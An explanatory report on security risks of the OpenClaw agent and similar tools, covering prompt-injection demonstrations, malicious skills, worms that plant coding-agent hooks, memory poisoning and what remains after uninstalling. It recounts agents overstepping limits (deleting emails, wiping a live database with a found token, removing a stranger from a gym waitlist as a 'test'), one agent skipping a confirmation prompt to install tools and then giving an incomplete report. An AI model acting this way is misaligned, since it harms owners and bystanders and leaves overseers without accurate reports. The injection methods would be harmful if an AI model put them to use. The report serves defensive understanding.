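The best documented case of prompt injection against OpenClaw is a demonstration by HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems. MITRE dates it to 3 February 2026. The researchers made a web page with text that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to organise the model's context. An agent that read the page treated the text as legitimate instructions and ran a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future prompts, so the researchers could keep sending the agent commands from their own server.

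For the attack to work, the agent only had to read a page, as it does in many ordinary tasks. The attacker did not need a stolen token or an exposed gateway. A single mistake by the model gave the attacker lasting control, so a model that resists most injected text could still cause serious harm if it fails once.

Zheng and colleagues summarise a test on a live OpenClaw installation in which attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time at first. After the researchers poisoned one part of the agent's stored state, such as its skills or memory, the rate rose to between 64% and 74%. The researchers chose and carried out the attacks themselves, so these rates don't predict how often an owner's agent will obey a hostile email.

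*Undercover on Moltbook*, by the security company Tenable, tested agents under more ordinary conditions. Tenable posted messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, asking agents to reveal information or run a command. The researcher reported "minimal success", though some accounts gave away information. The result is hard to interpret because some Moltbook accounts belonged to people pretending to be agents, and a determined attacker would have tried harder.

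Cruz describes a scenario in which an agent that handles its owner's inbox opens an email containing an instruction invisible to humans, and carries it out. The scenario is plausible, but Cruz does not report it as something that happened.

MITRE's review similarly lists prompt injection against OpenClaw as "demonstrated", but the poisoning of add-on software and the theft of data through an agent's tools as "realized", its term for techniques that attackers have used in practice. These classifications date from early February, only a few weeks after OpenClaw became popular.

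Zheng and colleagues point out that attacks through an agent's legitimate permissions can look like normal operations in the logs, so a real incident could be difficult to recognise. There are therefore likely more actual cases than publicly confirmed ones, perhaps by a lot.

### Harm without an attacker

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her overflowing inbox to delete or archive. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* (2026), the agent started deleting the emails instead. The task required permission to read mail, but the agent also had permission to delete it. With a read-only token, the attempt to delete emails would have produced an error message.

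A more damaging failure in April involved Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete PocketOS's live database and its backups. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in a post on X and said it affected rental businesses. As in the florist example, one credential gave the agent access to another system. The deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would probably have been too late to stop it.

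ABC News in Australia first reported the gym-booking case on 10 August 2026. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest account. Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, asked OpenClaw to book him into a popular class. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

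The agent reported that it had removed the first person in the queue as a test, and that Andrew was now third. He told it to reverse this, but it could not. The booking service checked a user's identity before making a reservation or adding somebody to a waiting list, but not before cancelling. Anyone with an account could remove a stranger, and only the stranger could rejoin, at the back of the queue. Andrew asked the agent to draft an email to the software company about the flaw, and he approved the draft.

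The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6 and dates the event to 30 April, more than three months before the news reports. It uses the word "reportedly", which is appropriate because the story rests on Andrew's account and the messages he received from the agent. The booking company told ABC News that it does not discuss specific security matters, and nobody seems to have contacted the person who lost the place.

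Reports also disagree about the order of events. The Next Web, citing ABC News, puts the cancellation before Andrew's question about the waiting list. *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, from Tom's Hardware, puts it after. The order affects how much the request is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something the gym offered no legitimate way to do, and so had in effect directed the agent to find a way around the problem. If the cancellation came first, that argument fails, because the agent was testing its powers on a stranger when no request called for it.

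In both versions, Andrew did not approve removing anyone. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, called the outcome an example of specification gaming, in which a system achieves a stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and not to give them broad access.

Tighter permissions on Andrew's computer would probably not have prevented this. The agent needed only his gym account, which any booking agent would need. A mistake in the booking service let that account remove other people, so a list of what Andrew thought his account could do would not have included it. Requiring his approval for each cancellation might have helped, if the agent's software enforced the rule and recognised the test as a cancellation.

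The person harmed had not installed the agent, granted it permissions or known that it existed. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, said those who might be liable include the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and the operator of the booking system. Australian law has not settled which of them would be liable.

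## Removal tests: what stays after an agent is uninstalled

Uninstalling an agent may leave a lot behind. The gateway may still be running, the operating system may restart it at the next login, and the mail service will keep accepting the agent's token. This residue falls into six kinds.

| What remains | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A process in memory | A gateway that is still connected to the owner's chat apps | Stopping the process, or restarting the computer if nothing launches it again |
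| A start-up entry | A record that launches the gateway at login | Deleting the entry |
| Program files | The OpenClaw package, or add-ons that the agent installed | Deleting the files |
| Stored secrets and settings | API keys, chat logins, conversation records and agent memory | Deleting the files and any backup copies |
| A system permission | Accessibility access on a Mac | Resetting or removing the permission in the system's settings |
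| Access held at an online service | A linked WhatsApp device, or a token for a mail account | Revocation at the service |

Some leftovers matter much more than others. Program files that nothing launches mostly take up disk space, but someone with a working token can open a mailbox from another computer.

If the gateway runs on a rented server, deleting the app from a laptop does not stop it, and OpenClaw's *Uninstall* tells owners to uninstall it on the server as well. Someone with several profiles, which are separate OpenClaw configurations on one machine, has to remove the data folder and start-up entry for each.

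### Removing only the package

Many people install OpenClaw with npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages. In early 2026, the security company OX Security tested removing it the same way. The company reported in *You Can’t Just “Delete” OpenClaw* that npm deleted the program but left a data folder on the disk containing keys and settings.

Uninstalling with npm also deleted OpenClaw's official uninstaller, which is a command within the program. An owner who found the official instructions afterwards could no longer run the command they recommended. OX points out that many people would not have seen those instructions in time, because the project's GitHub page did not include them and a Reddit comment recommended npm.

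The data folder stays because npm deletes only what it installed, and OpenClaw creates the folder separately. The consultancy Meta Intelligence found the same thing on Windows in February 2026. npm removed 682 packages but left the data folder, which held credentials, Telegram data, the agent's memory, its scheduled jobs, and the main configuration file with four backup copies.

OX also deleted secret keys through OpenClaw's web interface and found them still on the machine, but it does not name the file that held them. A backup may have kept an older version of the settings, or the same key may have been stored in more than one place, since OpenClaw lists at least four kinds of file that can hold readable credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that OpenClaw stored login tokens and API keys without encryption, so anyone who can open the leftover files can use any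 tokens or keys in them.

OX sells security products and published little about its method, omitting the operating system, the OpenClaw version and the number of attempts. The npm result is still convincing, because Meta Intelligence found the same and OpenClaw's own instructions describe removing the program and its data separately. The web interface result is weaker evidence because it comes from one loosely described test of an early version.

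OpenClaw has since given owners more control over where their keys are stored. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets management*, owners can store a reference to a credential in the configuration instead of the credential itself, but they have to choose this for each credential. OpenClaw says an audit command also searches for readable secrets and old leftovers. The command is most useful before removal, while the program is still installed.

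OX reports finding leftover secrets in a folder named after OpenClaw, but its manual deletion commands cover only folders named after Clawdbot. Someone who had already removed a newer installation with npm could follow those commands and leave the secrets in place. Losing the uninstaller is less of a problem than OX suggests, because OpenClaw provides a command that downloads a temporary copy of the program and runs its uninstaller.

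### Live processes and broken start-up entries

Deleting a program's files does not necessarily stop a copy that is already running, because its code is in memory. On Windows, Meta Intelligence removed OpenClaw with npm without stopping the gateway first. The gateway's process kept running and occupying its network port until the testers ended it by hand.

Meta Intelligence did not report whether this process could still answer messages, and some functions may have failed without their files. But a running gateway may still have open connections to chat apps and credentials in memory, so an owner should assume the agent works until the process stops.

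The testers also found a start-up entry whose program was missing. Windows tried to launch the gateway at every boot, failed and recorded an error. Without a program to launch, such an entry cannot read mail or run commands, so finding OpenClaw's name in a list of start-up programs does not prove that the agent is active. The entry could work again if a program reappeared at the location it points to, for instance after a reinstallation.

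Restarting the computer ends any running process. The start-up entry then launches the gateway again if the program's files are still there; otherwise it fails and the gateway stays off. For someone who removed OpenClaw with npm and then restarted, the main remaining problems are probably the stored secrets and OpenClaw's access to online services.

### How start-up entries work on each system

On a Mac, the entry is a small file in the owner's LaunchAgents folder. A system program called launchd reads it at login and keeps the gateway running. Removing the entry properly means unloading the job from launchd and deleting the file. If the owner only deletes the file, the job stays loaded for the rest of the session. If they only unload the job, launchd loads it again from the file at the next login.

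Newer Mac installations may have no entry at all. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS*, a fresh installation of the Mac app now starts the gateway when the app opens and stops it when the app quits. The always-on service is off by default. When it is on, the gateway keeps running after the app quits. Existing installations keep their previous setup.

Dragging the Mac app to the Trash may not stop the gateway either. The app copies everything needed to run the gateway into OpenClaw's data folder, and newly installed services run from that copy. Deleting only the app would leave both the copy and the start-up entry that launches it, so the gateway should return at the next login.

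Linux uses a program called systemd to manage background services. To remove the OpenClaw service, the owner stops and disables it, deletes its settings file and any backup of that file, and has systemd reload its list of services. A machine upgraded from a very old version may also have a service named after Clawdbot. OpenClaw's uninstaller checks for that service, but an owner searching for "openclaw" by hand would miss it.

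On Windows, the entry is a scheduled task. It launches a script that opens no window, and that script runs another that starts the gateway. OpenClaw's instructions are to delete the task and both scripts. In Meta Intelligence's test, OpenClaw's removal command deleted a script but left the task registered, because deleting the task required administrator rights. The command printed "Gateway service still loaded after uninstall", but only after two lines reporting what it had stopped and removed.

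A computer that takes commands from a gateway on another machine can have a separate background service, called a node host. According to OpenClaw, the node host has its own uninstall command. An owner who removes the gateway from a rented server therefore still has to remove the node host from the Mac at home.

### OpenClaw's current uninstaller

OpenClaw's uninstaller lists four parts to remove: the gateway service, the data folder, the agent's workspace and the Mac app. It selects only the gateway service by default. An owner who accepts that selection removes the start-up entry but keeps the configuration, conversation records and all stored credentials.

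The default used to remove more. In a July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Uninstall*, it selected the service, the data folder and the workspace. The new default makes it harder to delete useful work by accident and suits somebody who plans to reinstall. It is worse for somebody removing OpenClaw because of a security scare, since the agent stops but its tokens stay on the disk.

Owners can remove all four parts and preview what the uninstaller would delete. OpenClaw's *Uninstall CLI* recommends making a backup before deleting data. That is sensible if the owner may want the agent back, but the backup is another copy of the data folder and may contain the same secrets.

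OpenClaw loads background files from its workspace into the model's context, so a new installation that reuses an old workspace will also load any instructions an attacker has added to those files. OpenClaw's uninstaller keeps the workspace unless the owner selects it for removal. However, the default workspace is inside the data folder, so deleting that folder by hand also deletes the workspace.

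OpenClaw's uninstaller now reports partial failures more clearly. It gives the result for each part and returns an exit code that other programs can check for failure. If it cannot stop and remove the gateway service, it leaves the data folder and workspace in place but still tries to remove the Mac app. It also won't delete the data folder while a gateway it does not manage is running.

These checks keep the uninstaller from deleting files that a running gateway is using. They also mean that if removal fails, the credentials are probably still there, so the owner has to fix the problem and run the uninstaller again.

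The instructions have improved as well. The May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Uninstall* already explained how to remove a gateway that was still running after its command-line program was gone, but it did not cover partial failures. OpenClaw's notes for version 2026.8.1 list changes to make uninstall results more reliable and to report failed clean-ups on Linux. The February test on Windows predates these changes, and nobody seems to have published a repeat.

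OpenClaw's command-line program may remain even after a full run of the uninstaller. The owner has to remove it with the tool that installed it, which might be npm, pnpm, Bun or Git. Bun can leave a launcher file behind. A computer with several copies of Node may have OpenClaw installed under more than one of them. The OpenClaw project suggests opening a new terminal window to check whether the command still works, and warns against deleting a shared copy of Node because other programs may need it.

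### Permissions and online accounts

OpenClaw's removal instructions have no step for revoking macOS privacy permissions or the agent's access to online services, so both can remain even if the owner follows every step.

A leftover permission for the OpenClaw app has no immediate effect once the app is uninstalled, but it is worth removing in case somebody reinstalls the app. A leftover permission for Node matters more because other scripts can still use it.

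Deleting a token from the computer does not cancel it at the service that issued it. Anyone who had copied the keys before OX deleted them in the web interface could still have used them, even if OpenClaw had erased every local copy.

OX Security therefore advises owners to end the agent's sessions and replace its API keys at every connected service. In WhatsApp, the owner logs out the agent under "Linked Devices". Telegram has a similar list of active sessions. The owner cancels each old API key with the company that issued it.

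Deleting a token from the computer is enough in practice if nobody ever copied it, but an owner can rarely be sure of that. Revoking the token usually takes only a few minutes, so it makes sense even without any sign of theft.

City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) repeats a Shenzhen programmer's social media account of being billed 12,000 yuan (about $1,750) three days after installing OpenClaw, because someone had stolen an API key and used it. The article doesn't independently confirm the account, but it is plausible, and uninstalling OpenClaw would not have stopped the charges.

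Some exposed credentials do not appear in any service's list of connected apps. In the florist example, the agent could find the passwords for payroll and the customer database. Nobody issued them to the agent, so there is no connection to cancel. If the florist suspects an intruder, their only remedy is to change both passwords.

The best time to list the agent's accounts is before deleting its data folder, because the configuration files may be the only complete record of which services the owner connected.

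### Removing a Claude Code plugin

Claude Code shares this problem with OpenClaw. Its plugins can start background processes and connect to outside services, and uninstalling a plugin does not undo all of this at once. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), which describes the software as of November 2026, gives a seven-step removal procedure.

A user may have installed the same plugin in more than one scope, such as for a single project and for all of their work. The shell uninstall command removes the plugin from only one scope at a time, so the user has to check the others. The user then has to restart the session to end any monitors or server processes the plugin started.

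After a user uninstalls a plugin, its files stay in a cache for 14 days before Claude Code deletes them. If it was the user's last plugin, the files stay until the user installs another one, which may never happen. By default, Claude Code deletes the plugin's data folder when the user removes the plugin from the last scope where it is installed, but the user can choose to keep the folder.

Soldani also tells users to revoke any credentials they gave the plugin and to delete any integration it created at an outside service. Users who distrust whoever runs the catalogue it came from can remove that catalogue, which uninstalls every plugin they got from it. Finally, they should try to use something the plugin provided and confirm that Claude Code can't find it. This check is useful for finding leftover functions, but it would not detect a token that still works at an online service.

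### Software that the agent installed itself

An uninstaller removes the parts of a program that its developers know about. An agent with shell access can install other software, and the uninstaller may have no record of it.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes how this happened in a research laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lab's main agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recommended installing a command-line tool for Google's office services. A second agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the main agent's work, objected. The lab's head agreed to wait, and the main agent acknowledged an instruction not to install the tool.

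Six hours later, the lab's head forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The agent presented the tool as the answer to the lab's technical problems. The lab's head replied "continué", meaning for the agent to keep talking, but the agent treated this as approval to install the tool.

The agent's first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt, so it reran the command with an option that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 skills and overwrote the registry that listed the lab's own 17. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried to run an administrator command, which failed because the agent lacked the rights. The lab's head noticed and told it to stop about 12 minutes after forwarding the thread.

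The first clean-up came 18 hours after the incident began. The reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide package, and the main agent received a new rule against unapproved system changes. But the 107 skill directories were still on the disk, and the registry still left out the lab's original skills. A fuller examination found both problems three days after the incident.

The first review missed them because it checked installed packages but not the skill folder or the registry. The main agent had told the reviewing agent that the installation failed because a required program was missing. This was true of the final step, but the report left out the 107 skills that the main agent had installed.

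The skills came from a public repository for the Google tool. Cuadros and Maiga do not report that any of them was malicious, only that the agent's software could have loaded the leftover directories. This was a single incident in a system with very few restrictions, and one of the researchers built and ran that system. Their account of the clean-up is still fairly strong evidence, because it relies on system logs and a comparison of the files before and after.

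The lab knew it should have 17 skill directories, so finding 124 was an obvious sign of trouble. A home user would usually have no earlier list of the agent's skills, packages and start-up entries to compare against. The system-wide package would also be easy to miss when removing the whole agent, because it was outside the project's folder and none of the four parts that OpenClaw's uninstaller offers to remove covers unrelated packages.

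### Paid removal services in China

In March 2026, people in China began paying strangers to uninstall OpenClaw. City News Service reported advertisements for removal at home or by remote connection for 299 yuan, about $44, with a promise of "no residual files". Days earlier, some of the same online marketplaces had been full of installation services, which could cost more than 500 yuan.

Cao and Jiang report in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that "uninstall OpenClaw" was trending on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. One seller in Shanghai had completed more than ten transactions at 299 yuan. Sellers in other large cities offered similar services, but the article does not give a total.

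These reports are evidence that some people wanted help with removal, but not that their computers had malware or that anyone had broken into their accounts. According to City News Service, people were leaving mainly because of the cost of running the agent, and security was the second reason. Some customers had paid someone to install OpenClaw, so they may not have known how to remove it even if nothing was wrong.

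Neither report tested whether the sellers kept their promise. A seller could delete the program and its data folder, but to revoke the agent's access, they would have to sign in to the customer's mail, chat and other accounts. This would give a stranger much of the access the customer was paying to take away from the agent.

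## Malware reports and precedents: what residue can be used for

An owner who finds traces of OpenClaw after uninstalling it may fear that leftover code is logging keystrokes or stealing files. How realistic that fear is depends on what the traces are. They might be part of OpenClaw itself, such as a gateway that is still running, or malware that arrived with a skill or a fake installer. They might also be data and permissions that do nothing until another program uses them.

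In the table, "observed" means that criminals released software that does this, "demonstrated" means that researchers made it work in a test, and "inferred" means only that a program with the right permissions could do it.

| What remains | Logging keystrokes | Taking files or passwords |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own service | Inferred | Inferred |
| Malware from a skill, fake installer or poisoned package | Inferred | Observed |
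| Data or access that another program uses | Demonstrated on Android | Observed for agents' stored data; demonstrated on Android for leftover logins |

### Permissions for reading files and logging keystrokes

Reading files is the easier of the two, because a program that runs under the owner's account can already open most of the owner's files. The Mac's extra protection for the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders may not stop a program that has permission to control Finder.

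A Mac program needs the Input Monitoring permission, or the broader Accessibility permission, to record what someone types in other programs. Even then, macOS hides typing in standard password fields. OpenClaw did not list Input Monitoring among its Mac app's permissions in April 2026, but owners who turn on screen control give the app Accessibility. Windows generally lets a program watch typing in the user's other windows, except those running as administrator. On Linux, the older X11 display system lets programs watch the keyboard, while the newer Wayland normally prevents it.

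A program with permission to record keystrokes still needs code that does so. An agent with shell access could install that code if somebody instructed it to, so checking OpenClaw's own features can't rule out the danger.

### A gateway that keeps running

No removal test or malware report cited here shows an ordinary leftover OpenClaw gateway logging keystrokes. OX Security and Meta Intelligence, which tested removal, don't mention it, and neither do Trend Micro and Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, which studied malicious skills. This is fairly weak evidence that leftover gateways never do this, because the removal tests recorded what stayed on the machine and not what a surviving gateway did.

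File theft through a leftover gateway is easier to imagine. If the florist deletes the OpenClaw package but the gateway keeps running, with a working mail token and a scheduled inbox check, a hostile email could still redirect it. The florist would also have stopped installing security updates, thinking the program was gone. But nobody seems to have tested this attack on a half-removed installation.

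The closest precedent is Zoom, the video-calling program. In 2019, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh found that its Mac app installed a small web server that stayed behind when people uninstalled the app. His disclosure, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Zoom Vulnerability*, says the server would "happily re-install the Zoom client" if the user visited a web page. Any website could also force a visitor into a Zoom call with the camera on. *Zoom Vulnerability on Mac Lets Anyone Instantly Turn on Your Webcam* (Harding, 2019) also reported that deleting the app did not solve the problem.

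The leftover server reinstalled the program that could film people, though it did not film anyone itself. This is a warning about leftover permissions, which can look harmless because the app that held them is gone.

Leitschuh told Zoom about the flaw in March 2019 and published it on 8 July. The title of his post suggested that attackers might be able to run their own code on a victim's Mac, but Rapid7 (2019), a security company, pointed out that nobody had demonstrated this. Users could keep the camera off when a call began by changing one Zoom setting. Schick (2019) found no reports of attackers using the flaw as of 10 July. Apple fixed the leftover server that same day with a silent update that required no action from users, according to SecureMac's *Zoom security flaw puts you at risk (even after you uninstall)* (2019).

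A leftover OpenClaw gateway should be harder to misuse than Zoom's server, because it normally requires a token before it accepts commands, whereas Zoom's server responded to any website. But the gateway can do far more than start a video call. Apple would also find it harder to remove, because a forgotten gateway looks the same as one that its owner still wants.

### Password-stealing skills

The evidence of theft by malware that arrives through skills is much stronger. Trend Micro studied 39 OpenClaw skills that delivered a version of Atomic Stealer, the Mac malware mentioned earlier. The skills contained only instructions, which listed a fake command-line tool as a prerequisite. An agent that followed the instructions would visit a web page and run a command it found there, which downloaded the malware.

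Whether this worked depended partly on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped. GPT-4o either installed the tool silently or repeatedly prompted the user to install it. Both models are old now, and Trend Micro doesn't say how many times it tested each one.

The malware also needed the user's help. macOS's security check rejected the file, and if the user went ahead anyway, a fake dialogue box asked for their password. A final prompt asked for permission to control Finder. Trend Micro notes that OpenClaw users may already have granted this permission, in which case the prompt would do little to protect them.

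The malware then collected Apple Notes, documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, passwords and keys from Apple's keychain, and saved passwords, cookies and card details from 19 browsers. It also took Telegram and Discord messages and files from cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro does not list keystroke logging among the malware's functions. Keystroke logging would have added little, since the user typed the password directly into the malware's window and the browsers had already saved the others.

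This version of Atomic Stealer did not install anything to restart itself, so it would probably not be running a week later. But it had already sent the victim's files and passwords to the attacker, and uninstalling OpenClaw would not undo the theft.

The malware can also replace two cryptocurrency wallet programs, Ledger Live and Trezor Suite, with altered copies. Trend Micro did not see this happen during its test, but it managed to download the altered Ledger Live. A victim who removed both OpenClaw and the skill could still have an altered wallet program installed.

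Some other skills did leave code running. Unit 42 describes "auto-updater" skills from early 2026 that downloaded malware and registered a scheduled job on the computer, which kept the attackers' connection alive after the owner removed the skill. This is probably the clearest OpenClaw example of dangerous code that survives removal. OpenClaw's uninstaller deletes the gateway's start-up entry, but not a separate job created by malware.

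### What Unit 42 found in June 2026

After the first wave of malicious skills, ClawHub began scanning submissions. Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May 2026 and reported five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two of them appeared on 17 May and posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for share and currency traders. Both used the same false requirement as the earlier skills and led the agent to download a Mac password stealer named cluw. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and produced no verdict on the other.

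Another skill, omnicogg, delivered Atomic Stealer. Its creators padded the file that held the malicious instructions with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog described the skill publicly in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, and VirusTotal still rated it clean.

In its summary, Unit 42 counts two of the five skills as delivering password stealers because it puts omnicogg in a separate category for evading scanners. But Unit 42 also describes omnicogg as delivering one, so the correct number is three.

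The remaining two skills made money in other ways. One had the agent recommend financial products through links that earned the skill's publisher money, and the publisher could change the list of products at any time. The other had agents send cryptocurrency to the publisher's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a new coin. Both worked through the agent, so removing the skill should stop them, but it would not return money already sent.

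OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. This prevents new downloads but doesn't remove the malware from computers that already have it.

Unit 42 and Trend Micro both sell protection against such threats, but their main findings are convincing because they obtained the malicious files, explained how the files worked and published identifiers that other researchers can check. Neither says how many people lost data.

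### Malware that restarts when a coding agent opens

In May 2026, attackers used the settings of coding agents to keep their malware running. The attack began with TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building websites. According to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026), the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes on 11 May. They had inserted their own code into the project's automated release system, so the malicious packages carried valid certificates of origin. The malware was a worm that spread itself by stealing developers' publishing credentials and using them to infect other packages.

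On a developer's computer, the worm searched for passwords and keys. It also copied itself into the folder of the developer's current project and changed two settings files there, one for Claude Code and one for VS Code, a popular code editor.

Claude Code lets users define hooks, which are commands that run automatically on events such as the start of a session. The worm added a hook that launched its own code. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the recovered settings, which run the code whenever a session starts. Snyk describes the hook as running whenever Claude Code uses a tool. Kurmi's account is better supported because it shows the file itself. In both accounts, using Claude Code in that project restarts the malware.

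Uninstalling the infected package doesn't remove the hook. If the developer also uninstalled Claude Code, nothing would trigger the hook, but the VS Code setting would still run the malware whenever someone opened the folder. The worm could also install a background service on macOS and Linux that survived restarts.

That service makes the clean-up dangerous. Snyk reports that the service checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the owner's entire home folder if the owner had revoked it. Snyk therefore tells victims to disable the service before they revoke anything. Kurmi advises isolating the computer and copying its disk before revoking npm tokens. After an ordinary OpenClaw removal, revoking tokens promptly is still sensible, but anyone who suspects this worm has to deal with the malware first.

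Similar attacks followed. Snyk traces the first use of Claude Code's settings to an earlier wave on 29 April. Microsoft describes a variant, found in more than 400 npm packages, that used stolen GitHub credentials to add the altered settings to shared code repositories. A colleague who downloaded one of these repositories and opened it in Claude Code or VS Code could then start the malware without installing the infected package.

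*Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) reports that a successor called Hades planted settings for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code, and reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* describes a separate set of packages whose Claude Code hook can also remain after the packages are removed.

These attacks confirm part of the claim about leftover code, since criminals released malware that keeps stealing credentials after the victim removes the package that delivered it. However, the malware was the attackers' own code, and the coding agent only restarted it. Kurmi lists more than 100 places where the worm looked for saved secrets, including records of typed shell commands, but does not describe it logging keystrokes. The reports also concern coding agents, so they don't show the same thing happening through OpenClaw's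 settings.

### Data that other programs can use

The May worm also collected data that coding agents had stored. Snyk reports that it took Claude Code's session histories, which can contain code, commands and any passwords that came up. Kurmi reports that it also took the settings files of Claude and of Kiro, another coding agent. Similar malware could also read an OpenClaw data folder that npm had left behind, although OpenClaw is not among the AI tools that Kurmi lists.

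Researchers studied leftover data much more systematically on Android phones. *Life after App Uninstallation* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2016) examined 122 of Android's system services, background components that handle jobs such as printing, copying text and storing logins. The work took six person-months because the researchers read the source code by hand and tried to exploit what they found. In 12 cases, data left behind after an app was removed made an attack possible.

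One attack involved myMail, an email app with a million downloads. The app used an Android service to store the passwords for the user's email accounts. After the researchers uninstalled myMail, a malicious app they had written took over the stored passwords and logged in to the user's Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft Exchange accounts.

Another attack worked in the opposite order. A malicious app left a reference on the clipboard to a private file in an app the user had not yet installed. The reference stayed after the user removed the malicious app. Once the user installed the other app, any program on the phone could use the reference to open the file. The researchers reached a Yahoo mailbox, files in OneDrive and bank statements in the Chase app this way.

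The study also found that leftover data in Android's text service let a separate, malicious app monitor keystrokes. That app, not the leftover data, did the recording, and the attacker first had to get it onto the phone.

That condition was fairly easy to meet. The researchers submitted their attack apps, without code that would do real damage, to the Google, Amazon and Samsung app stores, which accepted most of them. The attacks also had a high success rate on ten devices from different manufacturers. Google acknowledged all 12 problems and rated seven as medium priority. The study used Android 5, so its results are weak evidence that these specific attacks would work on current phones.

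The Android precedent is also a poor guide to ordinary files on a laptop, as the researchers explain. Android treats each app as a separate user and deletes that user when the app is uninstalled, so another app may gain access to what is left. On a traditional computer, the files belong to the person both before and after removal. A malicious program running under the florist's account could already read OpenClaw's tokens while OpenClaw was installed, so leaving the data folder behind prolongs that exposure but doesn't create a new one.

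A leftover Accessibility permission for Node is closer to the Android cases, because other scripts can inherit it. A malicious script that the owner installs months after removing OpenClaw might be able to record keystrokes without a new permission prompt, although none of the malware reports describes this.

### Instructions left in an agent's memory

Residue can be text as well as programs. Many agents save notes about their owner and their work, and load them into the model's context in later sessions. If a hostile email gets the agent to save a sentence in those notes, the agent may treat it as a trusted instruction from then on.

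Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that deleting a malicious email does not undo the changes it has already made to an agent's memory. Replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious skill either. An owner who responds to strange behaviour by switching to a more cautious model may therefore leave the same hostile notes in memory for the new model to read.

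*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies altered memory and settings as one of seven categories of threat from skills. It attributes much of the danger to one-time approval, after which a skill can read files, download code and open network connections without asking the user again. In December 2025, researchers demonstrated this by running real ransomware through a skill.

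The npm worms used altered settings in real attacks, but the best OpenClaw example of altered memory is still HiddenLayer's demonstration, in which a web page led an agent to add the researchers' instructions to its future prompts. Matsuoka also considers a much larger attack, in which many agents carry a hidden instruction to destroy data until a later message activates it. Researchers have shown that the separate parts can work, but Matsuoka found no public record of the whole sequence happening as of 5 August 2026.

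An instruction in memory also has no effect unless an agent reads it. After the owner has fully stopped and removed OpenClaw, a poisoned notes file can do harm only if a new installation or a different agent loads it.

### Rebuilding a skill after its removal

An agent that stays installed might also rebuild a skill its owner has deleted. Suppose the florist removes a skill that exported customer records unsafely. An old conversation may still show each step, and an archive may hold a draft of the script. If a later request leads the agent to that material, it could write the script again.

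In August 2026, Shan, Qian and colleagues tested this problem in *OBLIVION*. The paper cites the Android study as a precedent because in both cases the visible item is gone but the system still holds enough to recreate what it did. In each of its benchmark's 88 attack cases, a skill has been removed from the agent's list, but traces remain in places such as its memory, old conversations or archived files. An attack succeeds only if the traces lead to a specific result, such as a new script, a new entry in the list of skills or a call to the deleted function, and not if the agent merely reads or discusses the old material.

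Without defences, all 88 attacks succeeded. With the researchers' own defence, ten did, or 11.4%.

The defence first searches six places for traces of the deleted skill and removes them together, so that no copy stays in memory after the one on disk is deleted. It then labels any remaining material from the skill and tracks it as the agent works. The agent may read or summarise this material, but the defence runs a check before the agent turns it into something lasting or usable.

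These were controlled tests with dummy data. The researchers simulated the outside actions, the code execution and the changes to the skill list, and they built every attack case to include enough material for a rebuild. The 100% result therefore shows that deleting a skill's entry can leave everything needed to restore it, but it does not measure how often a real agent would restore one. The researchers also ran a version with responses from a DeepSeek model, but fixed programs, not live systems, determined the results.

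The 11.4% figure may also make the defence look stronger than it is. Across all 160 cases in the benchmark, which include harmless tasks, the defence blocked an action in about 13. In about 73 others, it only recorded a warning and let the action continue. Yet 78 fewer attacks succeeded, and blocking can explain at most about 13 of those. The rest must come from the initial clean-up or from the way the benchmark counts warnings.

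A simpler version of the defence blocked about 13 actions, recorded about nine warnings and reduced the number of successful attacks by 22, the sum of the two. This suggests that the warnings account for part of the reduction. Shan and colleagues caution that such warnings are not evidence of protection in real use.

The defence also interfered with some legitimate work. On 128 harmless tasks that resembled restoring a deleted skill, the success rate fell from 84.4% without a defence to 74.2% with it, and to 18.8% with a more aggressive version. Some loss is hard to avoid, because a florist who asks the agent for a new, safer export script is asking for something very similar to the one they deleted.

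## Tests of defences: limiting what an agent can do

The OBLIVION defence blocked some legitimate requests along with the attacks. Owners face a similar trade-off when they limit an agent that is still installed. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that this is the "fundamental tension" in such systems, because more access makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous.

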